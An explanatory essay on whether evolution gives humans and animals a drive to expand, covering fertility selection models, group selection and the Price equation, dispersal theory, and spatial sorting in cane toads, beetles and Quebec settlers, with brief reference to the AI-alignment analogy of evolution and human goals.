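In *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online material for their book on the dangers of AI, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that wanting children is different from wanting to spread one's genes. They note that people compete far harder for promotions and places at elite universities than for the chance to donate to sperm or egg banks, which have to pay their donors. Most tyrants also did not try to use their power to have thousands of children.

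Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a new treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery. It makes the person immune to every illness and extends healthy life, without changing their personality. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that many parents would be thrilled for their children to have it, and that nearly everyone would accept it once it was cheap and reliable. If so, parents care about their children and not about the DNA inside them.

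The thought experiment is less decisive than it looks, because DNA matters to selection only as a carrier of heritable traits. If the new machinery passed the parents' traits on to grandchildren as DNA does, the family would have changed the material of inheritance without losing fitness. If it passed on none of their traits, parents might hesitate to accept it. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves accept that people may care about passing on some of their traits.

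Sperm donation is a better test of whether men aim to spread their traits. A donor can have many biological children with almost no effort or expense, so a man with that aim should be willing to pay to donate. Few men show any interest. Adoption is also evidence against such an aim, because adoptive parents take on all the work of raising a child who carries none of their genes. Most people seem to want a child to know and bring up.

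The desire for children is much closer to reproduction than lust is, so the slogan that people wanted "sex, not reproduction" is wrong. But this desire is still a proxy motive, and usually a limited one. Parents who wanted two children and have two do not normally feel they have fallen short because they could have had eight.

### Will selection now favour the wish for children?

When sex regularly led to births, people who wanted sex tended to have children whether or not they planned to. Where people can choose whether to have children, those who want many will tend to have more than those who want few. If their children inherit the desire for a large family, genetically or through upbringing, it should become more common.

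How fast high fertility spreads depends on how many children keep the trait. Suppose that women in a minority making up 1 percent of the population average 4 children each, while other women average 1.6. Suppose also that people marry within their own group, and that survival and generation length are the same in both groups. If every child keeps the trait, the ratio of minority to majority grows by 4 ÷ 1.6 = 2.5 times each generation, and the minority reaches half the population in about five generations, or roughly 140 years.

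Suppose that only 60 percent of the minority's children keep its ways, so that its effective fertility is 2.4. If we ignored the children who leave, the ratio would grow by a factor of only 1.5 each generation, and the minority would reach half in a little over eleven generations. But if those children join the majority and have families of its usual size, the minority never reaches half.

| Minority's share of the population | After 5 generations | After 11 generations | Long run |
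|---|---|---|---|
| All children keep the trait | 50% | Over 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 60% keep it, leavers ignored | 7% | 47% | Nearly 100% |
| 60% keep it, leavers join the majority | 6% | 24% | 33% |

In the last case, the minority levels off at one third of the population because the children who leave it keep joining the majority. To become more than half, it would need to keep more than 70 percent of its children. Even at one third, it would raise the average for the whole population to 2.4 children per woman, which is above replacement, so a minority can keep a population growing without becoming the majority.

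Arenberg and colleagues give a simple condition for when this fails. Let F be the number of daughters per woman in the high-fertility group, and p the share of them who keep its ways. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks when

p × F < 1

A high-fertility minority with 4 children per woman, about 2 of them daughters, shrinks if fewer than half of the daughters stay in it. Arenberg and colleagues also consider a case in which daughters can move both into and out of the high-fertility group. Women in that group have 1.2 daughters each, and 80 percent of those daughters stay in the group. Other women have 0.33 daughters each, and 75 percent of those daughters stay in the lower-fertility group. The population still declines by a little over 1 percent per generation, even though daughters clearly resemble their mothers.

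F can also fall. Arenberg and colleagues report that religious American women have more children than other American women, but that completed family size fell by about 20 percent in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. A group can therefore grow faster than its neighbours even while its own fertility is heading below replacement level.

Collins and Page are more confident that fertility will recover. Their model changes a country's fertility, f, every five years by

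Δf = (h²/g)(θ − f)

Here h² is the heritability of fertility, the share of the variation in family size that comes from genetic differences. They set it at 0.3, in the middle of published estimates. The number of five-year steps in a generation, g, is 6. θ is the number of children in the average child's family, which is larger than the average family size because large families contribute more children to the average.

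Using this model for countries that have completed the demographic transition, Collins and Page project world fertility of 2.21 children per woman at the end of the century, compared with 1.82 under the United Nations' method. They project a world population of 12.4 billion in 2100, compared with 11.3 billion.

Much of this result comes from Collins and Page's assumption that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard pattern for counts of random events. For any such distribution, θ equals f + 1, so the bracket is always 1 and fertility rises by 0.3 ÷ 6 = 0.05 every five years, apart from random variation. That is 0.3 children per generation in every low-fertility country, without limit and regardless of changes in wages, housing or customs. Arenberg and colleagues point out that fertility in developed countries did not change in this way over the previous half century.

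Collins and Page acknowledge that they assume no new shocks or lifestyles that would lower fertility. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, centre their model on such lifestyles. In it, people inherit preferences from their parents but also learn ways of living from others. In a population where everyone has large families, many people might prefer a different life but have no example to copy. Once an example appears, it spreads quickly and fertility falls. People who prefer large families despite the alternative then make up a growing share of the population, and fertility recovers. But if attractive new lifestyles keep appearing, fertility can stay low.

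The expected recovery in fertility has not yet happened. In *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, Collins and Richards (2012) proposed that a recent rise in fertility in developed countries was the start of a broad return to above-replacement levels. Ten years later, according to Arenberg and colleagues, all the leading long-term projections showed world fertility continuing to fall.

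Some evidence still supports the case for eventual selection. Collins and Page cite a study of Danish twins in which the heritability of women's fertility rose from near zero before the demographic transition to as much as 0.4 or 0.5 during it. We would expect such a rise if choice let inherited differences in people's wishes affect how many children they had. They also cite American estimates of between 0.24 and 0.76 for the heritability of people's desires, ideals and expectations about family size. But such figures vary with time and place. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France the link between the size of the family a woman grew up in and the size of her own was twice as strong for women born in the late 1920s as for women born in the 1960s.

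Selection might also favour traits other than a wish for children. Collins and Page do not commit to any particular trait, and they list conscientiousness, physiology and the ability to attract a partner as other possible influences on family size. Carelessness with contraception could spread in the same way as a wish for children, since both lead to births.

If the wish for children does grow stronger, it will probably remain a wish for children. A population in which everyone wanted six would have a powerful expansion tendency, even if none of its members had an expansion drive. A woman who wanted six children and had them would have what she wanted, whether or not her descendants later outnumbered her neighbours'.

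## Traits that spread a group and traits that spread an individual's genes

A country whose people all wanted six children would grow quickly, even if none of them cared about growth. But selection does not favour every trait that helps a population grow or last. A trait that helps everyone in a group will still tend to disappear from that group if members who lack it benefit even more.

In an 1871 passage quoted by the philosopher Samir Okasha, Darwin suggested that a tribe whose members were always ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good "would be victorious over most other tribes". Darwin also saw that, within such a tribe, the people who made the sacrifices would do worse than those who let others make them. Whether self-sacrifice spreads depends on which effect is larger, and Darwin had no way to compare them.

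### Restraint for the good of the group

In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals regulate their own numbers. Yudkowsky's essay *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* describes how Wynne-Edwards and others applied this idea to predators, which they thought would breed less to avoid exhausting their prey. On this theory, a group whose members bred less than they could would last longer and spread further, because it would avoid famine and could send colonists to places where less restrained populations had crashed.

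But restraint also benefits animals that don't practise it. Suppose some foxes have fewer cubs, so that more rabbits survive. The other foxes will have more cubs, which will eat those rabbits too. The tendency to hold back would become rarer with each generation, even if the foxes were heading for a famine that restraint would have prevented.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, John Maynard Smith in 1964 and George Williams in 1966 argued that selection between groups was inherently weak. Mathematical models seemed to show that it had significant effects only in a narrow range of conditions. Richard Dawkins later called the main problem "subversion from within".

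According to *Multilevel selection* (Goodnight, 2005), Williams also argued that biologists should explain a trait by the simplest kind of selection that could have produced it, and look further only if the evidence shows that this is not enough. The rule favors individual selection as the explanation for many apparent cases of restraint. For example, a smaller brood can leave a bird with more surviving chicks. Yudkowsky reports that in the cases Williams examined, the traits closely matched what would be best for the individual. Goodnight objects that anyone who follows the rule will never accept group selection as long as a lower-level explanation is possible, even though that explanation may be false.

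According to Yudkowsky, restraint spreads when C/B < F_ST, where C is what an animal loses by practising restraint, B is what its neighbours gain, and F_ST is the average relatedness between an animal and its neighbours. This is Hamilton's rule applied to neighbours instead of known relatives. Goodnight argues that relatedness in Hamilton's rule is more generally the proportion of a population's variation that lies between groups, which processes other than kinship can also increase.

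The condition can be hard to meet. In one simulation that Yudkowsky cites, altruism lowers an animal's fitness by 3 percent, and a group of only altruists is twice as fit as a group with none. Each group has 25 members, and migrants from other groups replace 20 percent of those that die. Altruists and selfish animals then coexist. If the groups have 50 members instead, or if altruism lowers fitness by 6 percent, the altruists disappear.

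### Separating the two effects

George Price published a way to describe this kind of selection in 1970. Okasha gives the version for a population without groups, in which selection changes a trait's average value by the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Here it is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring, and negative if they leave fewer.

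If the population consists of equal-sized groups, and offspring inherit the trait unchanged, the equation splits into two parts:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z)]

An individual's trait value is z, and its number of offspring is w. Z and W are the group averages of z and w. On the left, w̄ is the average number of offspring in the whole population, and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait value after one generation. The between-group term, Cov(W, Z), is positive if groups with more of the trait leave more offspring per member. The within-group term, E[Cov(w, z)], is the covariance inside each group, averaged over the groups. *The Price Equation* (2015) derives a more general form that adds a correction for offspring that differ systematically from their parents.

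In an invented example, two groups have 100 animals each. Restrained breeders make up 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B. If p is the restrained share of a group, each restrained breeder in it leaves 1 + p offspring and each unrestrained breeder leaves 1.2(1 + p). Both types leave more offspring in a group with more restrained breeders, but unrestrained breeders always leave 20 percent more than restrained breeders in the same group.

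| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained share at the start | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Offspring of restrained breeders | 80 × 1.8 = 144 | 20 × 1.2 = 24 | 168 |
| Offspring of unrestrained breeders | 20 × 2.16 = 43.2 | 80 × 1.44 = 115.2 | 158.4 |
| Restrained share one generation later | 76.9% | 17.2% | 51.5% |

Restraint becomes rarer in both groups but more common overall, because group A produces more of the next generation. The between-group term is 0.072 and the within-group term is −0.048. Their sum is 0.024, and dividing it by the average of 1.632 offspring gives a rise of about 1.5 percentage points in the overall frequency of restraint.

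This result depends on how different the groups are. If they start at 60 and 40 percent restrained, the between-group term shrinks to 0.008, the within-group term becomes −0.072, and overall restraint falls from 50 to 46.1 percent. Restraint would hold steady at 50 percent if the groups started at about 76 and 24 percent. In Goodnight's terms, about 27 percent of the variation would then lie between the groups, compared with 36 percent in the first case and 4 percent in the second.

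Even the gain in the first case would be temporary. If the two groups stayed separate under the same rules, restrained breeders would peak at about 53 percent of the combined population after three generations, fall below half by the seventh, and keep declining towards zero. If the animals instead mixed after one generation and formed two new groups with equal shares of restrained breeders, the overall share would fall from 51.5 to 46.9 percent in the next generation. For restraint to last, something has to keep bringing restrained breeders together, such as a few relatives founding each new group, so its survival depends heavily on how far animals move before they breed.

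A group of only restrained breeders would double every generation, while a group with none would grow by only a fifth. Restraint would therefore make a group expand fastest, but selection within each mixed group removes it.

### What happened to the beetles

The mathematics did not rule out that real populations met the conditions for group selection. Yudkowsky says observation did more than the models to settle the original dispute, because it showed that predators did not restrain their breeding and often exhausted their prey. The biologist Michael Wade then created the conditions for group selection in the laboratory.

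Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, kept separate populations of flour beetles and selected among whole populations every 37 days. He favoured populations with many adults in one treatment and populations with few in another. The populations responded within three or four generations and at times differed from the unselected controls by more than 200 percent.

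Over five 37-day intervals, the average size of the control populations fell from more than 200 adults to about 50. Wade attributes the fall to selection among individuals within each population. If he is right, traits that helped individual beetles compete with their neighbours reduced the number of adults in their populations by about three quarters.

Wade traced the differences between treatments partly to changes in fecundity, development time, body size and cannibalism. Flour beetles eat one another's eggs and young, so more cannibalism can keep a population small. Yudkowsky mentions only the cannibalism, and contrasts it with the peaceful restraint that Wynne-Edwards's supporters had hoped for. This slightly oversimplifies the result, because fecundity also changed and beetles that laid fewer eggs may have contributed.

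One reply to Yudkowsky, *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?*, argues that the experiment supports group selection because the population sizes fell, however the beetles brought this about. That is correct and compatible with Yudkowsky's point. Selection between groups can change a group's size without making its members behave in the way a person would choose for that purpose.

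When selection favors groups of a certain size, it doesn't follow that their members have a motive to produce that size. A beetle that eats an egg gets a meal, and its brain doesn't need to represent the size of the population. Likewise, a population selected for high numbers could grow because its adults ate fewer eggs, but a beetle that leaves eggs alone doesn't necessarily have a drive to expand the population. Group selection can produce proxy motives, just as individual selection does.

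### The modern view

Other experiments support Wade's result. Goodnight lists a dozen laboratory studies of group selection, on traits that include leaf area in a small plant, emigration rate in beetles and egg production in hens. All of them found a significant response, usually larger than the classical models predicted.

He gives two main reasons. Many early models assumed that the members of successful groups would mix together before forming new ones, which destroys the differences between groups. Wade kept his groups intact, so differences could build up over generations. The models also assumed that the effects of genes simply add up, but the size of a beetle population depends partly on how its members interact. Selection among groups can favour individuals that do well together even when none of them would do well elsewhere.

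Goodnight tested this with communities of two species of flour beetle, which he selected for population size or emigration. The communities responded to selection, but the differences between the selected lines disappeared when he separated the species. He then paired each selected species with an unselected strain of the other, which restored the differences in emigration but not those in population size. The response in population size seems to have depended on keeping together the particular partners that had evolved together.

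The best-known example is William Muir's work with hens, which David Sloan Wilson, a prominent defender of group selection, describes in ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 14*. Muir bred one line from the most productive hen in each cage and another from all the hens in the most productive cages. Egg production fell in the first line because the selected hens were aggressive birds that laid more by suppressing their cagemates. In the second, it rose by 160 percent in six generations.

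The hens in each cage were sisters, so some biologists call this kin selection. Wilson replies that they were sisters in both lines, so kinship can't explain the difference between the two methods. But he also says that housing sisters together put aggressive hens in some cages and peaceful ones in others, which created large differences between cages for selection to act on. Kinship was therefore part of the reason the second method worked so well, whether or not we call the process kin selection.

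Biologists still disagree about whether kin selection and group selection are two descriptions of the same process. *The Price Equation* derives both from the same mathematics and concludes that they are equivalent. Marín, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, deny that multilevel selection is mathematically equivalent to inclusive fitness theory. On either view, a trait that leads an animal to help others and have fewer offspring itself can still spread if the benefits go disproportionately to others with the same trait.

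Biologists now use "multilevel selection" to mean selection that acts at two or more levels at once. Groups may multiply or die out at different rates, or an individual's success may depend on its group as well as on its own traits. This is a much broader idea than Wynne-Edwards's. It could include a plant that sets fewer seeds because its neighbours are tall, even though those neighbours did not grow tall for the good of the group.

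Marín and colleagues found 280 studies with evidence of selection at more than one level, 100 in natural populations and 180 in laboratories. This is good evidence against the claim that multilevel selection has no empirical support. It does not show how often selection between groups prevails, because a study counted as support if it measured selection at different levels, even when the lower level was stronger. In the 2025 preprint, Marín and colleagues directly compare selection between groups with selection among individuals in 19 field studies. In some, selection between groups was stronger and opposed selection among individuals. In others, the two had similar strength and direction, or individual selection was clearly stronger. Marín and colleagues also acknowledge that studies which found no selection at the higher level probably often went unpublished.

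The laboratory results also need care, because an experimenter who discards most groups in every generation imposes selection between groups far more consistently than a forest or a pond probably would. Wilson answers that the groups in these experiments formed much as they might in nature, and that a critic who finds one set-up artificial can run another. That is fair, but only field studies can show how strong selection between groups usually is. Even Goodnight, whose work supports group selection, says the theory that animals regulate their own numbers for the group's sake is a dismal failure.

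### Has humanity done what selection favours?

The difference between a group's success and an individual's is also central to a dispute about humanity. Some writers on AI cite contraception as a warning, because selection "trained" humans to reproduce but they ended up with other aims. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, replied in 2024 that humans fit what selection favours surprisingly well.

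Grace's argument depends on a broad idea of selection. She says it favours whatever tends to exist, which includes not only genes but also ideas that people remember, tools that people copy, and rocks at the bottoms of mountains. Modern humans may not have fifty children each, but our species has a reasonable chance of lasting for a very long time and reaching other stars and galaxies, which very few things could do. Grace finds it striking that crude urges that worked well 200,000 years ago have brought us this close. She accepts that we are not trying as hard as we could and that we may yet destroy ourselves.

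Jacob Cannell makes a similar case in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, but he argues from what has already happened. He measures a species' success by the number of copies of its defining genes. By this measure, he says, humans have done more than ten thousand times as well as a typical great ape species. Human intelligence would have been a failure for evolution if it had made us stop reproducing and die out. He points out that nobody has found the ruins of an earlier intelligent species that died out this way.

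Critics of both arguments reply that selection favours variants that become more common relative to their rivals, not the survival or size of a species as such. One critic of Cannell imagines a gene whose carriers leave slightly more offspring than non-carriers, but each copy of which slightly lowers everyone's reproduction. To use invented numbers, suppose everyone leaves 1.05 offspring when nobody has the gene and 0.95 when everybody has it, and carriers always leave 5 percent more than non-carriers. The gene will take over, and a population that was growing by 5 percent a generation will shrink by 5 percent instead. After a hundred generations of shrinking, less than 1 percent of it would remain.

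A critic of Grace makes the same point about the Price equation, which has no term that rewards a population's total existence. In the example of the restrained breeders, if every animal in both groups left half as many offspring, the 200 parents would leave 163 young instead of 326. The equation would still show restraint rising from 50 to 51.5 percent, even though the population would be shrinking instead of growing.

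One commenter on Cannell's post objects that relative frequency can't be the right measure, because a gene that cut a population from a million to ten would get a perfect score if all ten survivors carried it. Although that would be a disaster for the species, relative frequency only describes which variants selection spreads, not whether the outcome is good for anyone. The example is therefore a reason not to use "success" as a synonym for what selection favours. Cannell replies that his argument does not depend on the exact measure, because humans are a success by any reasonable one. But a gene's share within a species cannot show whether the species has succeeded.

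Cannell's better reply is that selection also acts on larger units. A species ruined by its own genes dies out and leaves room for others. According to a comment on *group selection update*, selection among species is less controversial than selection among groups because species exchange few or no genes, so migrants cannot erode the differences between them. Cannell's critics accept that selection among species happens, but think that selection within species has a far larger effect.

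Selection among species also requires many species. With only one technological species, we cannot calculate a covariance between intelligence like ours and survival. For the same reason, the absence of ruins is weak evidence. It might mean that intelligent species rarely stop reproducing, or only that intelligent species are rare. We also would not be here to notice if our own ancestors had failed, a problem that Cannell acknowledges.

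A species can also become numerous for reasons that have little to do with its members' own aims. A commenter on Cannell's post suggests measuring success by a population's total body mass, and notes that only cattle then outrank humans, because people breed them for food. This doesn't show that cattle want to spread more than deer do. Human success may likewise depend largely on farming and medicine, which people developed for many reasons besides having more descendants.

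Cannell offers some evidence about motives. He mentions the old nobility's concern with bloodlines, the command to "be fruitful and multiply", and the Sumerian who lives for the success of children and kin. These are better evidence for an expansion drive than any population figure, and it would be surprising if no one had ever had such a drive. But a duke who wants a legitimate heir to inherit an undivided estate has a much narrower goal than having as many descendants as possible. Cannell also says that success should be judged for the species, and that the failings of individuals, even most of them, are irrelevant to it. On that view, humanity's success is very weak evidence of what most individuals want.

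Grace's measure has a different weakness in that almost anything could satisfy it. If selection favours existence in general, a mountain counts as a success, and so does the cold, nearly uniform universe that may eventually replace us. Her forecast is more informative than her measure, because a species that settles many galaxies is unusual by any standard. If the forecast comes true, our lineage will have shown a very strong tendency to expand, even if most people never cared about space and a small minority did the settling.

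Another critic of Grace objects that people may also want to survive and colonize the galaxy because doing so helps them get other things they want, so it is no surprise if most people want this. Selection would then explain those other desires, but it need not have given us a separate desire to spread.

Someone who wants a settlement on Mars as insurance against a disaster on Earth would at first build the same rockets as someone who wants to spread for its own sake. Their behavior would differ later, because only the first person has a reason to stop once the insurance is good enough.

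## How a tendency to spread evolves in animals

A population can enlarge its range only if some of its members leave their birthplace to breed elsewhere, which biologists call dispersal. Many animals die attempting it. The risk may be worth taking if home is drying up, but it is less obvious why an animal should leave a home that is as good as anywhere else. Frank (2013), in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, describes an extreme case. Some male insects leave the fig where they developed, even though they could mate inside it and have very little chance of finding another fig that contains mates.

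### Why leave a good home?

William Hamilton, whose rule about helping relatives came up earlier, and the ecologist Robert May showed in *Dispersal in stable habitats* (1977) that selection can favour a great deal of dispersal even when every place is equally good and conditions never change.

In the simplest version of their model, the habitat has many identical sites, each with room for one adult. Every year each adult produces many offspring genetically identical to itself, then dies. A share d of the offspring leave. Each leaver survives the journey with probability p and lands at a random site. The young at each site, whether they stayed or arrived, then compete on equal terms for the single place.

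If no offspring ever left home, every parent would have exactly one successor, on its own site. A mutant parent that sent some of its young away would still be certain to keep its own site, because no strangers would arrive to compete for it, and it would have some chance of winning others. Leavers can therefore invade a population that stays at home, even if few of them survive the journey.

To find where this stops, let everyone in the population send away a share d, and let one mutant parent send away a share x. If we count young in units of one parent's whole brood, the mutant's home site holds 1 − x of its own young and pd strangers. Every other site holds 1 − d + pd young before the mutant's few arrive. The number of sites the mutant's offspring can expect to win is

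W(x) = (1 − x)/(1 − x + pd) + px/(1 − d + pd)

The first term is the chance of keeping the home site, and the second is what the leavers win elsewhere. The share d is stable if a mutant gains nothing by sending away slightly more or slightly fewer, so the slope of W must be zero at x = d:

p/(1 − d + pd) − pd/(1 − d + pd)² = 0

This simplifies to d = 1 − d + pd, and so to

d* = 1/(2 − p)

If nine out of ten young that leave survive, about 91 percent of the young should leave. If half survive, 67 percent should leave, and if only one in ten survives, about 53 percent should. The share that should leave never falls below half.

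The last figure is high because offspring that stay compete mostly with their siblings. If each brood has 1,000 offspring and one in ten leavers survives the journey, about 526 of each brood leave and 474 stay, and the stayers meet about 53 strangers. One more stayer would have a 1 in 526 chance of winning the site, but nine times out of ten it would be taking the site from a sibling with the same genes, which gains the parent nothing. One more leaver would have only a one in ten chance of arriving, but it would then have the same 1 in 526 chance of winning a site, and any win would be at a stranger's expense. The parent gains equally from either, so the balance is stable. Similarly, in Frank's account of the figs, a male that outcompetes his brothers mostly replaces their sperm with genetically similar sperm.

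Hamilton and May point out that the stable strategy for individuals is not the best one for the population. In the example, about 47 percent of the young die on the journey every year, even though every site would have been full if they had stayed home. This is the reverse of the restrained breeding in the previous section, which helped the group but became less common within it.

The population in this model also never expands, because there is nowhere left to expand into. Selection for dispersal can be strong even in a species whose range has not changed for a million years. Animals that disperse would settle empty land if it appeared nearby, but they did not evolve to disperse for that reason.

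Frank warns against using such a formula to predict the rate in a real species, because it leaves out too much. It is better for comparisons. For example, it predicts that more young should leave when those competing at home are more closely related.

### Parents and offspring disagree

So far the parent has controlled which offspring leave. In sexual species, a mother is equally related to all her young, so her inclusive fitness is the same whichever of them holds the home site. But full siblings are related to each other by only one half, so an offspring that takes the site from a sister still gains, though less than if they were unrelated.

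Frank's general formula covers both cases. Let c = 1 − p be the chance of dying on the journey, and r the relatedness between whoever controls the decision and the young competing at home. Then

d* = (r − c)/(r − c²)

and no one should leave if c is as large as r. With one breeding female per site, r is 1 when the mother decides, ½ when the offspring decide and are full siblings, and ¼ when they are half siblings.

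| Chance of surviving the journey | Share leaving if the mother decides | If full siblings decide | If half siblings decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% | 77% | 49% | 0% |
| 90% | 91% | 82% | 63% |

If half the young that leave die, a mother does best when two thirds of her young leave, but each offspring does best by staying. Motro (1983), in *Optimal rates of dispersal. III. Parent-offspring conflict*, found lower dispersal rates when the offspring decide than Hamilton and May had found, and concluded that their simplified method had failed. According to Frank, the results differ because Hamilton and May assumed that a mother mates once, while Motro implicitly assumed that she mates several times, so her offspring are half siblings.

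Parents and offspring also conflict over how far the young should go. Starrfelt and Kokko, in *Parent-Offspring Conflict and the Evolution of Dispersal Distance*, find that selection favours longer distances when the mother controls dispersal, as she does when it depends on tissue she supplies. This control need not involve a mind, since a plant can exert it through the way it builds the covering of its seeds.

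Selection sometimes favours staying. Kisdi (2016), in *Dispersal polymorphism in stable habitats*, considers a landscape that combines single sites with one large patch where thousands of unrelated young compete. In the large patch, a young animal that stays hardly ever displaces a sibling, so leaving has only drawbacks. The mixed landscape can support two types at once, one that never leaves and one that sends away more than half its young. *Kin selection of time travel* finds that competition among relatives also favours dormancy. A seed that lies in the ground for years, like one that travels, can avoid competing with its siblings.

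### Sorting at the edge of a range

In Hamilton and May's model, every site is always occupied. When a species moves into unoccupied territory, a second process begins. It requires neither competition among siblings nor any reproductive advantage.

Suppose that half the animals in a founding population move one kilometre a year and half move two, all in the same direction, and that each leaves one offspring of its own type. After ten years, the two types are still equally common, but every animal more than ten kilometres from the starting point is fast. This is frontier selection, in which those who advance fastest come to make up the leading edge of a spreading population.

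Shine, Brown and Phillips (2011), in *An evolutionary process that assembles phenotypes through space rather than through time*, call it spatial sorting and add a further step. The animals that spread fastest can breed only with one another at the edge, because the slow ones are far behind. One may move quickly, another may have more endurance, and another may travel in straight lines. Some of their young inherit several of these traits and spread faster than either parent. Shine and colleagues compare this to a race between rowing boats whose crews start out randomly mixed. If the organizers stop the race now and then and let neighbouring boats exchange rowers, some of the leading boats will end up with better crews than any boat had at the start.

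One test of the idea used a computer model in which an animal's genes had no effect on how many offspring it left. After 500 generations in a space of fixed size, there was no net selection on the tendency to disperse. After 100 generations of expansion into empty space, genes for dispersal were common at the front.

Shine and colleagues argue that this process is not natural selection, because the genes spread at the front without helping their carriers survive or reproduce. That is partly a matter of definition, and the two processes mix at real fronts, where the first arrivals may also find more food and fewer rivals. But the distinction matters for motives, because a trait common at the front may have brought animals there without benefiting them in any other way.

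Many of these traits have nothing to do with minds. On expanding fronts, lodgepole pines have seeds with more wing for their weight, and crickets are more often the large-winged type. Burrs and ticks travel on other species, and Shine and colleagues expect sorting to favour parasites that make their hosts less ill, since a sick host falls behind. Sorting may also reduce the ability to spread. If every insect that can fly leaves an island, those that remain will breed with one another, and their descendants may eventually lose their wings.

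### Cane toads

People released cane toads in north-eastern Queensland in 1935, in a failed attempt to control insect pests. According to *Constructing an Invasion Machine*, the toads' range grew by between 1 and 15 kilometres a year in the first decades, and later by 55 to 60 kilometres a year. Radio-tracking showed that toads in long-settled areas moved less than 10 metres a night on average, while those at the invasion front moved more than 200 metres.

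Such a difference need not be genetic. *Tracking Cell Movement in Two‐Dimensional, Fragmented Microcosms Reveals Dispersal Syndromes and Strategies* reports that single-celled organisms that left a patch differed from those that stayed, even though all came from one clone. In the toads, however, captive-bred offspring of front-line animals inherited both the higher rate of movement and the straighter paths, even when raised in the same conditions as the offspring of other toads. This suggests that toads at the front don't move more only because they are somewhere new. *The accelerating anuran* reports that differences in how the toads hop also persisted in animals raised in captivity.

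Leg length is the best-known change in the toads, but the evidence on it is the least straightforward. Shine and colleagues cite evidence that longer-legged toads are over-represented at the front. A later study, *It is lonely at the front*, found that legs became shorter relative to the body as the toads crossed Australia, then longer again in the populations that had spread furthest. Long legs help toads leap away from predators but may be poorly suited to travelling slowly over rough ground night after night.

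Fast dispersal also seems to harm front-line toads. Shine and colleagues report that the traits which help toads disperse also cause spinal injuries, and that highly dispersive toads die at a higher rate. Bower, Yasumiba and colleagues (2018) disputed the spinal finding in *Spinal arthritis in cane toads across the Australian landscape*. In a wider sample of 2,415 toads collected over five years, they found that body size predicted spinal arthritis, and they linked the condition to hot climates rather than fast dispersal.

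The two sides then reanalysed the data together. In *Spinal arthritis in invasive cane toads is linked to rate of dispersal* (2019), Brown, Schwarzkopf and colleagues conclude that both were right, because arthritis is more common in populations founded by fast-moving toads and also in the tropics. Since the former opponents agree on this conclusion, it deserves more weight than either of their earlier claims.

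If fast toads left no more offspring than slow ones, ordinary selection could not explain why toads became faster, and sorting would be the likely cause. Shine and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has the data to settle this. Spinal arthritis in fast toads suggests that speed may reduce breeding, but an arthritic toad may still have bred before it became lame, or bred more than its rivals because it reached an uncrowded pond.

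Whatever the cause, toads at the front of the spread set out more often than their ancestors did, go further each time and turn back less. Those habits can carry a species across a continent without any toad having any mental representation of the continent, the edge of the range or the toads behind it.

### Beetles in a row of dishes

The toads invaded Australia only once, so nobody can say how fast they would have spread without evolving. Two experiments published together in 2017 measured how fast beetles spread without evolving.

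Ochocki and Miller (2017), in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, released 50 bean beetles at one end of a line of 144 dishes joined by short tubes, with seven black-eyed peas in each dish. Each generation had two hours to move between dishes, then bred where it ended up. In nine of these invasions, they left the beetles where they had gone. In nine others, they mixed all the beetles together after the two hours and put them back at random, keeping the number of males and females in each dish the same. This prevented fast beetles from gathering at the front.

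After ten generations, the unshuffled invasions had gone 8.9 percent further on average than the shuffled ones. Descendants of the beetles at their front dispersed further when tested under common conditions, but did not reproduce any faster. The variance in speed among the unshuffled invasions was 41 times that among the shuffled ones, and the two slowest of all 18 invasions were unshuffled.

Ochocki and Miller suspect "gene surfing". One or two beetles often founded the population of a front-line dish, and their descendants carried onward whatever genes the founders happened to have, good or bad. Sorting tends to make a front move faster, but with so few founders, chance can have the opposite effect.

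Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne (2017), in *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, used the same method with flour beetles in 60 lines of containers. After eight generations, beetles descended from the front dispersed 92 percent more than beetles from the core of the same populations. They also dispersed 35 percent more than shuffled beetles, though the uncertainty range for that figure just includes zero. The difference appeared only at low density, so a beetle's tendency to leave depended on how crowded it was.

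Populations of front-line beetles multiplied 9.9 percent more slowly than those of shuffled beetles. Weiss-Lehman and colleagues think the most likely reason is that harmful genes had been carried along as the front advanced. The unshuffled populations still spread 6 percent faster, because their greater mobility outweighed their slower growth.

Neither experiment produced animals that both moved more and bred more, the combination we might expect from a general urge to expand. Some theories predict that fronts will favour early or prolific breeding, and Ochocki and Miller cite one study that found a faster life cycle there, but other studies found lower fertility or no change. Fronts seem to accumulate both traits that get animals there and accidents that come with them.

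The increases in speed were also small, at 6 to 9 percent over eight or ten generations. They do not establish that evolution caused most of the toads' acceleration, although the toads had many more generations to evolve. Ochocki and Miller note that invasions can accelerate for reasons other than evolution, and that these reasons are hard to rule out in field studies.

### Settlers in Quebec

Shine and colleagues speculate that the first people to cross oceans were unusually flexible, cooperative and ready to move. In *Deep Human Genealogies Reveal a Selective Advantage*, Moreau, Bhérer and colleagues (2011) used the genealogies of more than a million people to reconstruct a much more recent and well-documented expansion, the settlement of part of Quebec between 1686 and 1960.

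Most people now living in the Saguenay–Lac-Saint-Jean region descend from people who lived on or near the moving edge of settlement. Moreau and colleagues attribute this mainly to the women there, who had 20 percent higher effective fertility (roughly, the number of their children who had families in turn) than women in the settled core. If that advantage lasted five generations, a frontier line would have about two and a half times as many descendants as a core line.

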